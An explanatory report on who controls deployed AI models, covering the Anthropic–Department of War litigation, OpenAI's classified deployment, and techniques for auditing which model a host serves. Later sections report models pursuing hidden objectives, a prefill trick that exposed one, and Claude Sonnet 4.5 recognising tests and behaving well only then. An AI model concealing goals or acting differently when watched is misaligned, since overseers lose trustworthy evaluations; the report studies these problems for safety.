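The fullest public description of this control is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin based that description largely on sworn statements from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers. Anthropic supplies each model to the department or to one of its main contractors, and others run it. One of those contractors is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System runs Claude on classified networks (Tillipman, *Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026).

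For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs software that detects and sometimes blocks harmful requests, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the detection software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot see how the department uses the model.

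Anthropic also cannot alter a model after delivery. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model and offer it as a replacement. The department and outside cloud companies test the replacement with prompts that imitate real tasks, and the department decides whether to install it. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

This left Anthropic unable to say whether its tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that when Bloomberg asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he did not know.

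### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring similar wording in every contract for AI services. Tillipman notes that in the memo Hegseth gave the department 180 days to comply and told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

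Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He also pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a ban on unlawful surveillance would not be enough.

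Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. three days later. If Anthropic refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

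On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though the government later conceded that no statute gave him that power. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts heard the case.

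### The government's case for operational control

Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the department had crossed one of its red lines. He also feared hidden "backdoors" and thought the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

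Anthropic replied that it had no such access. WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that the company repeated this in a 96-page April filing to the appeals court in Washington. By then the government had begun to back away from the claim. Michael's sworn statement of 17 March warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off, but his statement of 24 March discussed only the risk in future updates. The government later told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

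The government's remaining argument was stronger. Anthropic decides through training what Claude will refuse to do, and nobody can read those decisions from the weights. A military that needs a new model every few months has to keep accepting new weights from the same supplier. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the concern was the current model or the one the department would need three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

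The government also argued that military decisions belong to elected leaders, who, unlike a supplier's executives, answer for the conduct of a war. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. If so, an officer might have had to wait for the company's answer during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei publicly agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

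Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. The executive had raised it with a software supplier, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

Refusing to sell for two purposes is much less like a veto if the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to one of them. But Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that officials would use "government powers" to keep it until they had a replacement. If the report was true, the department had good reason to worry about depending on a single supplier. The report also suggests that Anthropic could not have withdrawn Claude even if it had wanted to.

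### Four rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation, but sped up the case |
| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled the government's actions unlawful |
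| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

In April the Washington judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. After that, Anthropic could not take new Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies.

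Lin's case concerned a 2010 law aimed at an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system. She concluded that the law covered hidden attacks, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism.

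Lin also relied on what officials did after the designation. Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo. Two days later, on 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. Lin left the department free to use ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, writing for himself and Judge Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble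 intentions", but the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

They also accepted that a "clean break" was reasonable, because reviewing every military use of Claude would have been slow and expensive. They found no retaliation, since the department had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety and removed it only after the contract dispute.

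Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the hostile acts listed beside it, and warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

Both courts accepted that Anthropic could not control Claude after delivery. They differed partly because they applied different laws and partly because they considered different kinds of control. Lin focused on the usage policy, which the department could ignore without Anthropic knowing, while the Washington majority focused on training, which continues to shape a model's answers wherever it runs. The majority also relied on cases in which Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic had since resolved those cases, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

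In one incident the government cited, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nothing in Lin's record suggests that anyone built in the refusals maliciously. Still, the agency had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem, and a military unit at war might not be able to wait.

The majority was right that training gives a developer lasting influence, but every developer has that influence. Even one that removed all of a model's refusals would be deciding how it behaved. The ruling therefore gives the government wide discretion over which suppliers to exclude. National Law Review suggests that an ordinary software company could now qualify as a risk because it can send out updates or cut off a customer for not paying.

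On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

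### OpenAI keeps its safeguards running

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on the day of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that it has more guardrails than any earlier agreement of its kind, including Anthropic's. OpenAI accepted the wording "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused, but relies on controls it can operate itself.

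OpenAI runs its models for the department only in the cloud, with classifiers and other safeguards around them that it calls a "safety stack". It can update the classifiers, and it says the design lets it check independently whether the department has crossed OpenAI's red lines on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI employees with security clearances work alongside the military.

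| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Platforms that contractors and cloud companies operate | Cloud only, not on devices in the field |
| Safeguards around the model | A monitor that cannot block requests and whose scores Anthropic cannot see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| How changes reach the system | The department tests and approves each new model | OpenAI updates its classifiers; whether the department must approve is not public |
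| Permitted uses | Those in the usage policy, which bans two | All lawful purposes, with limits tied to law and policy |
| If the customer breaks the terms | Anthropic has a contract claim but may never find out | OpenAI may find out and can end the contract |

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only rule makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because such weapons would need a model on board. The rule does keep OpenAI's weights off drones and missiles. But a model in a data centre could still help choose targets for people or weapons elsewhere to attack. Tillipman cites reports that Claude proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's system. To prevent such misuse, OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers, its staff or the contract.

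The contract's ban on autonomous weapons is narrower than OpenAI's public red line. It bars the department from using the system to "independently direct" such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance that covers commercially purchased personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

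The government therefore accepted a supplier with far more control than Anthropic had. OpenAI can change its classifiers while the system is in use, and a classifier that blocks a request during an operation would do what Michael feared from Anthropic. The main difference was that OpenAI had agreed to serve every lawful purpose. The department seems to have cared more about whether a supplier accepted its authority than about what the supplier could technically do.

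### Tillipman's argument about contracts

In an article written in March, soon after the two companies' paths diverged, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued that the United States now regulates military AI largely through private agreements, which bind only the parties that signed them. Once a model is inside a government system or another company's product, she wrote, the supplier can in practice enforce a term only as far as its technical controls reach.

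A contractor that thinks the government has broken an ordinary federal contract must usually keep working during the dispute. If it wins, it normally receives money, perhaps years later. But many AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual procurement rules and offer only remedies the parties negotiated. If the model reaches the military through a contractor such as Palantir, the limits on its use may be in a separate contract between the two companies.

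Ending the contract is also a poor way to enforce a limit on use. It cuts off acceptable uses as well, and it comes only after the use the developer objected to has happened.

Tillipman also finds OpenAI's wording weak because its limits refer to laws and policies that the government interprets, and its ban on surveillance covers only intentional surveillance. An analyst could therefore obtain private information about Americans while running a broad search for another purpose. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. Tillipman replies that outsiders cannot tell how this would work without the full text.

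She thinks the safety stack may be OpenAI's most meaningful protection, because it can stop a use before it happens. But if it blocks something that the contract's "all lawful purposes" clause permits, it is unclear which prevails. Hegseth's memo favours the clause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he hoped the government would keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests that the safeguards depend partly on the department's willingness to tolerate them.

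Her argument fits Claude's usage policy well, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it. It fits less easily with refusals that a developer trains into a model, because these work without any connection to the developer. Few other technical controls would survive on a completely closed network. The Washington ruling treats such refusals as grounds for excluding the supplier, and the government may also try to forbid them elsewhere. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause to stop AI systems refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies.

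### What the contract papers show

The Intercept sued for the department's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. It published its findings in September 2026. It is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

Under agreements with the Pentagon from July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would each build prototypes worth up to $200 million. The companies promised access to their best models, briefings on their future plans and forecasts of the risks. In return, the Pentagon could share test data and briefings on military operations. A developer that cannot see prompts on a classified network may therefore still learn a good deal from its customer, if the customer chooses to share it.

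OpenAI's amendment of 27 February lets its engineers work with combat commands and in theatres of war, which supports the company's claim that its own staff are involved. But the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section, which is the most likely to cover what OpenAI can see, which safeguards it may change and who prevails in a disagreement. Readers therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of its control from the released papers. Later versions of the contracts list more items for the Pentagon to buy, but the government withheld their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

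None of the released papers for Google or xAI has an oversight section. This is only weak evidence that the two companies have less control, because The Intercept is still waiting to receive their agreements on classified networks.

Two documents indicate that the department asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals. The department and OpenAI say these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such term. If so, the department at least considered limiting the safeguards that OpenAI presents as its main protection.

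### Weights at laboratories and companies

In January 2025, before Los Alamos National Laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network, OpenAI announced a plan to work with Microsoft to install a reasoning model on Venado. This plan led to the copy of OpenAI's o3 on the machine. Under the plan, scientists from two other nuclear weapons laboratories could also use the model, and researchers with security clearances would review its uses and advise on safety.

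Claude's removal from other laboratories shows how quickly a customer can stop using a model. After Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Claude.

Google Cloud sells companies a similar arrangement, a version of Gemini for their own data centres. Google and Nvidia announced in April 2025 that this version would use Nvidia's Blackwell chips with confidential computing.

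Confidential computing is harder to manage on a closed network. The machines can't fetch the decryption key from the developer, so the developer has to put the key, or a service that releases it, inside the customer's building. The customer also has unlimited time with the hardware, which makes physical attacks easier than in a cloud company's data centre.

A developer could limit that risk by issuing keys that expire, so that the model stops unless the developer renews them. But an expiring key would also be a kill switch, which Anthropic told the courts it did not have. If the Washington ruling stands, a supplier that protected its weights this way could give the government a reason to exclude it. A military customer would probably insist on a key that never expired, and the developer would then have to trust the customer not to extract the weights.

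The public record does not show whether confidential computing protects Claude Gov's weights from the contractors that run it. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, which shows that the government trusted it with secrets but does not show that it could check how others guarded its weights. Guards, cleared staff and isolated networks make theft by outsiders much harder, but they also make it harder for the developer to discover a copy made by an insider.

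Updates to a closed network are slow for the same reason. Somebody has to bring in each new model, and the customer has to test it before relying on it. This protects the customer from unwelcome changes, but a flaw that the developer has corrected elsewhere may persist for months. OpenAI's cloud design probably allows faster corrections to its safeguards, though not necessarily to the model.

### Removing a model

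On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days, or by 1 September. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*, citing the news site Defense One, had estimated that removal would take at least three months. Staff would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the models, work out new ways to share it with intelligence agencies, which also use Claude, and then check that each replacement behaved as the military expected.

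Removing Claude took longer than that. In late September, ETV Bharat reported that the appeals court's decision allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude. Lin's March order, which blocked one of the two designations, may have slowed the removal.

The March order covers products on systems and networks, and contractors' use of those products. Nothing public shows whether the department or its contractors also had to destroy stored copies of the weights, or prove to Anthropic that they had. Anthropic cannot search a classified network for leftover copies, and any that remained would keep working without Anthropic's help.

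## How can anyone check a model they cannot look inside?

The Pentagon tested each new version of Claude Gov before installing it. Most customers never receive a model they can keep and test, so they must trust the host about which model wrote a reply. A host could save money by answering some prompts with a smaller model, and a customer reading a single reply would rarely notice.

### Is the host serving the model it names?

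A customer can check whether a host is running the model it claims to run by comparing the host's replies with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to both, collected about ten replies to each prompt, and tested whether the two sets could have come from the same source. In the summer of 2024 they checked 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models. The replies from 11 of them differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

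A difference in replies does not prove that a host is cheating. Hosts often store weights at lower precision to save memory, add their own instructions to the prompt, or change the temperature, a setting that controls how readily the model picks less likely words. Each of these changes the replies even when the host runs the right model. A host that swaps the model for only one request in ten is even harder to catch, because the other nine replies are genuine.

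Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for that case. The auditor needs the text of the host's replies and its own copy of the model the host claims to run. It feeds each reply through the copy, which gives a probability for every token that could have come next. The "surprise" of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens score high. Each reply then gets a score:

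z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the copy gives one token a 90 per cent chance and another a 10 per cent chance at every step, the unlikely token should appear about three times in a 30-token reply. A reply with three unlikely tokens scores 0, and one with nine scores about 3.65. In theory, only about one genuine reply in 740 scores above 3.

Changing the temperature shifts the scores of all the replies together, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies with unusually high scores. Mei and colleagues therefore find the temperature at which the batch's scores balance around zero, then count the replies that still score above 3. They set the threshold for this count by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible set-ups with different temperatures, repetition penalties and precision. The test flags a model when more than five to eight replies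 out of 200 score above 3, with the exact threshold depending on the model and the length of the replies.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that offered one of two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. No service failed more than 6.9 per cent of its audits. They had classed these services as honest from the providers' own descriptions and a short probe, so they could not rule out that some were cheating carefully. To imitate dishonest hosts, they mixed replies from a substitute model with genuine ones. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a host that replaced one reply in ten.

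| Claimed model | Substitute | Replies of up to 30 tokens | Replies of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Related model that uses only part of its weights for each token | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
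| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Related model that uses only part of its weights for each token | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

When an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had to tolerate the same range of honest set-ups, it caught no swaps in short replies if one request in ten was swapped. The new test is weak at detecting the previous release of the same model. On the developer's own platform, it missed that release's longer replies at least 93 per cent of the time, even when the host swapped a quarter of the requests. But the two releases are the same size, so that swap would save a host little computing, and the test is best at catching the swaps that save the most.

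An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU, so a customer could run it repeatedly. But with the service that had the highest false-alarm rate, a customer who ran the audit every month would more likely than not get a false alarm within a year.

The test also requires the claimed model's weights, so the developer of a closed model can run it but customers can't. Anthropic, for example, could buy access to Claude on Bedrock as an ordinary customer and score the replies against its own copy. It would have to use accounts that Amazon didn't recognise as Anthropic's, since a dishonest host could serve the real model to anyone it suspected of testing.

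Customers of a closed model can compare a seller's replies with those of the developer's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, made this comparison for "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell them. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services, and they tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven failed a check of whether they answered in the model's characteristic style, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

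Zhang and colleagues caution that even a match with another model's style is grounds for suspecting substitution, not proof of it, and that a service that passes today may change models tomorrow. Their results show what happens when a seller has neither a contract with the developer nor a reputation to lose, so they don't carry over to Amazon or Google, which have both.

### Checks that open-weight developers publish

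Anyone may host an open-weight model, and the developer gets the blame when a host runs it badly. Users kept telling Moonshot AI that its Kimi K2 Thinking model scored worse than advertised. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong settings caused many of these cases, but Moonshot also found a stark gap between outside hosts and its own service on one benchmark, and then similar gaps across many providers.

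Moonshot responded with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks released with Kimi K2.6. The first confirms that the host enforces the right settings. Others cover reading text in images, handling varied pictures, calling outside tools in the correct format, and completing a full programming task. Another uses hard mathematics problems that require long replies, because some faults, such as excessive compression of the weights, show up only at that length. Moonshot publishes its own service's scores for comparison, including 98.4 per cent on the mathematics. Running all six checks in sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

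These checks are useful to a host that wants to run a model correctly, and Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so they can test before launch. The checks are a weak defence against a dishonest host, because the questions are public and the host could recognise them and send only those to the full model.

### What an iPhone checks before it sends a request

Outsiders can use statistical tests to check a host by its replies. Attestation, in which hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, gives them more direct evidence. Apple uses it so that a customer's phone can determine whether to send a request.

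Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too complex for the phone. It ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres until June 2026, when Apple extended it to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. Google owns those machines, but Apple alone decides what they run. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's devices trust only software Apple has cryptographically approved, so phones should refuse to use a server if Google has altered its software.

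Apple promises to publish every program the servers run, in compiled form, so that outside researchers can check for violations of its privacy commitments. It also plans to let them work on live servers in a research mode. In ordinary confidential computing, outsiders have to trust only what is inside the protected area. Apple treats everything from the firmware to the host's operating system as software it must disclose, because an attacker who controls the host can sometimes infer secrets without entering the protected area.

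Apple also records every Google machine in the system in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions, which makes it harder to add a tampered server unnoticed. For components that could leak users' data if tampered with, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a forged signature from Google's security chip alone should not be enough to make a phone trust a tampered server.

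Amazon's Bedrock offers its customers nothing comparable to Apple's system, but Apple's system was also incomplete at first. Apple said in June that it would add its full protections gradually during the summer preview, and MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* noted the same limitation at launch.

### Who an Apple user still has to trust

A user still has to trust Apple, which writes and approves the software. Publishing programs helps only if someone can tell what they do, and compiled code is hard to read. Perfect Forward's *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, written before the move to Google's data centres, found that researchers could not yet confirm that the source code Apple had released matched the programs its servers ran. Trail of Bits, a security firm that reviewed Meta's similar system for WhatsApp, warned that changing a single instruction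 in one program could create a backdoor.

Apple also relies on two outside companies, Fastly and Cloudflare, to strip the user's network address from each request. This stops an attacker who controls one server from steering a particular person's requests to it. If both companies conspired with Apple, that protection would fail.

Perfect Forward points to attacks that broke the protections of Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. Apple takes X-ray and optical scans of its own servers' circuit boards during manufacture, and of a sample after installation, and compares them with reference images. Apple's description of the Google machines mentions the ledger but no such scans. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of the system it uses to prepare Private Cloud Compute servers, so part of the assurance comes from auditors rather than from checks a phone can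 make.

Attestation can fail even when the chips work as designed. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that a researcher earned $150,000 for finding a flaw in Apple's system, since fixed, that let a tampered test server give the same attestation as a clean one. Apple probably helped expose the flaw by opening the system to researchers, and few other hosts of AI models invite that kind of scrutiny.

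Apple's announcement also leaves unclear whether a user can learn which company's building handled a particular request, which some regulated businesses need to know. A developer raised this question on Apple's forum in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*.

### Proving a test result without handing over the model

Besides identifying which model is running, an auditor may want to measure how often it helps with dangerous requests, or check whether it treats groups of people differently. The developer could send the auditor the weights, but that would create another copy to protect.

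Under a proposal called attestable audits, the auditor's tests run on the model inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware signs a record of which model ran, under which conditions and with what result, so outsiders don't have to trust the auditor's staff or machines. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, adapts the idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to hide the model and its scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the procedure was fair.

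In Bicakci's design, the signed record links fingerprints of the original application, the cleaned-up text that the model read, the model with its scoring rules, and the resulting score. Without seeing the weights, an appeals board can check that the declared model read the application unaltered and that nobody changed the score afterwards. Bicakci stresses that the record does not show that the score was a good one. Anyone relying on the record also has to trust the chip maker.

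Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip. In 2024, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* proposed that developers publish test results with a zkSNARK, a short mathematical proof that a model with fixed, private weights achieved those results. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and it reveals nothing secret. For large models, the obstacle was the time needed to make the proof. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights.

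Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 with collaborators at two universities and the company StarkWare. FlashProve needs about nine seconds for the same amount of text on a single H100 GPU. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers some 16 million requests. Each proof then shows that the weights with that fingerprint produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts a proof for a 1,024-token request at about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

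Making the proof still takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. No host would do that for every reply, but it might not have to. If a checker picked one reply in 1,000 at random, after the host had sent it, and demanded a proof, the host would need only 7 to 9 per cent more GPU time. If the host had used another model for one reply in ten, each demand would have a 10 per cent chance of picking a reply that the host could not prove, and 44 demands would have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.9⁴⁴).

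CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems in Argentina and the company LambdaClass, is based on a similar idea. The host of an open-weight model keeps serving it on ordinary GPUs and makes cryptographic commitments that an auditor can check later. Its designers place it between statistical tests, which a host can fool, and full proofs, which they consider too expensive for commercial use.

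FlashProve would let an outside evaluator confirm that the model it tested is the one the public gets, which evaluators currently take on trust, but it is not ready for that use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than a normal working conversation, and works only with models that activate part of their weights for each token. It proves replies from a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and makes no random choices, so a commercial service's reply could differ from the one FlashProve can prove. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, which most closed developers keep secret. Anthropic also does not guarantee that the design in its paper, the formally proved protocol and the working code match exactly.

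### How much access an auditor needs

A provable test result is only as informative as the test. In a March 2025 exercise, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged several teams to discover it. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25* reports that the team with ordinary API access failed. Another team had the training data and could write the opening words of the model's replies. The team began one reply with a private note about something the model must remember not to mention, and the model completed the sentence.

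An auditor who can only send prompts may therefore miss what one with more access would find. Companies can instead bring auditors inside, where they can work on the model without taking it away. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can use unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the staff who built them. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.

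OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect what they can conclude. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that assessors would have the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. Outsiders will learn more from such assessors than from any test through an API, but they will have to take more on trust because nobody outside can repeat the work. A proof could complement embedded auditors by showing that the version Apollo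 examined is the one OpenAI later sells.

### What the weights reveal about behaviour

These methods can all establish, with varying confidence, which weights produced a reply, but a matching fingerprint doesn't show how the same weights will respond to the next prompt. Researchers had hoped mechanistic interpretability would let them predict that from a model's internals.

For several years, researchers tried to map combinations of artificial neurons to concepts such as "cat" or "God". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how hope for this approach faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" could respond to text unrelated to religion. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from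 trying to fully reverse-engineer models.

Anthropic's team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on 3 December 2026, that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months over its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms. One reason he gave for urgency is that developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning out. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

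Partial tools for examining a model's internals have already caught misbehaviour that ordinary tests missed. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a Google DeepMind team, describes how Anthropic's researchers found the pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8 per cent of cases. The subtraction only partly removed the effect of test recognition, so the true rate may have been higher.

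*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. It trains two copies of the model together. One describes a snapshot of the original model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. The closer the match, the more information the description must have carried. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

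They also tried the method on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI agents given the descriptions investigated it more successfully than agents without them, and could succeed even without the training data. This improves on the 2025 exercise, but the auditors knew there was something to find. The method's training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so an investigator has to confirm each lead by other means. Anthropic uses such tools in its production monitoring, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

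Nearly all of this requires readable weights and plenty of computing power. API customers cannot see the weights or the model's internal activity, and neither can customers that run an encrypted copy on their own machines. A host with a readable copy could try, if its contract with the developer allowed it. People who download open weights are in the best position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, with ready-made versions for popular open models.

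A fingerprint is still useful to a customer that has to rely on testing. A bank that has spent two months testing a model can use the fingerprint to check that those results still apply to what it is running, and test again if the fingerprint has changed. The fingerprint has to cover the standing instructions and the surrounding software as well as the weights, since changes to those can also alter the replies.

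But a model could pass every test and still misbehave in response to a phrase no tester tried. Neither the bank nor the developer can currently rule that out by examining the weights. The bank can limit the damage by restricting which systems the model can reach and requiring a person to approve large payments. These limits work whatever the weights contain.

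## What do governments require of those who hold weights?

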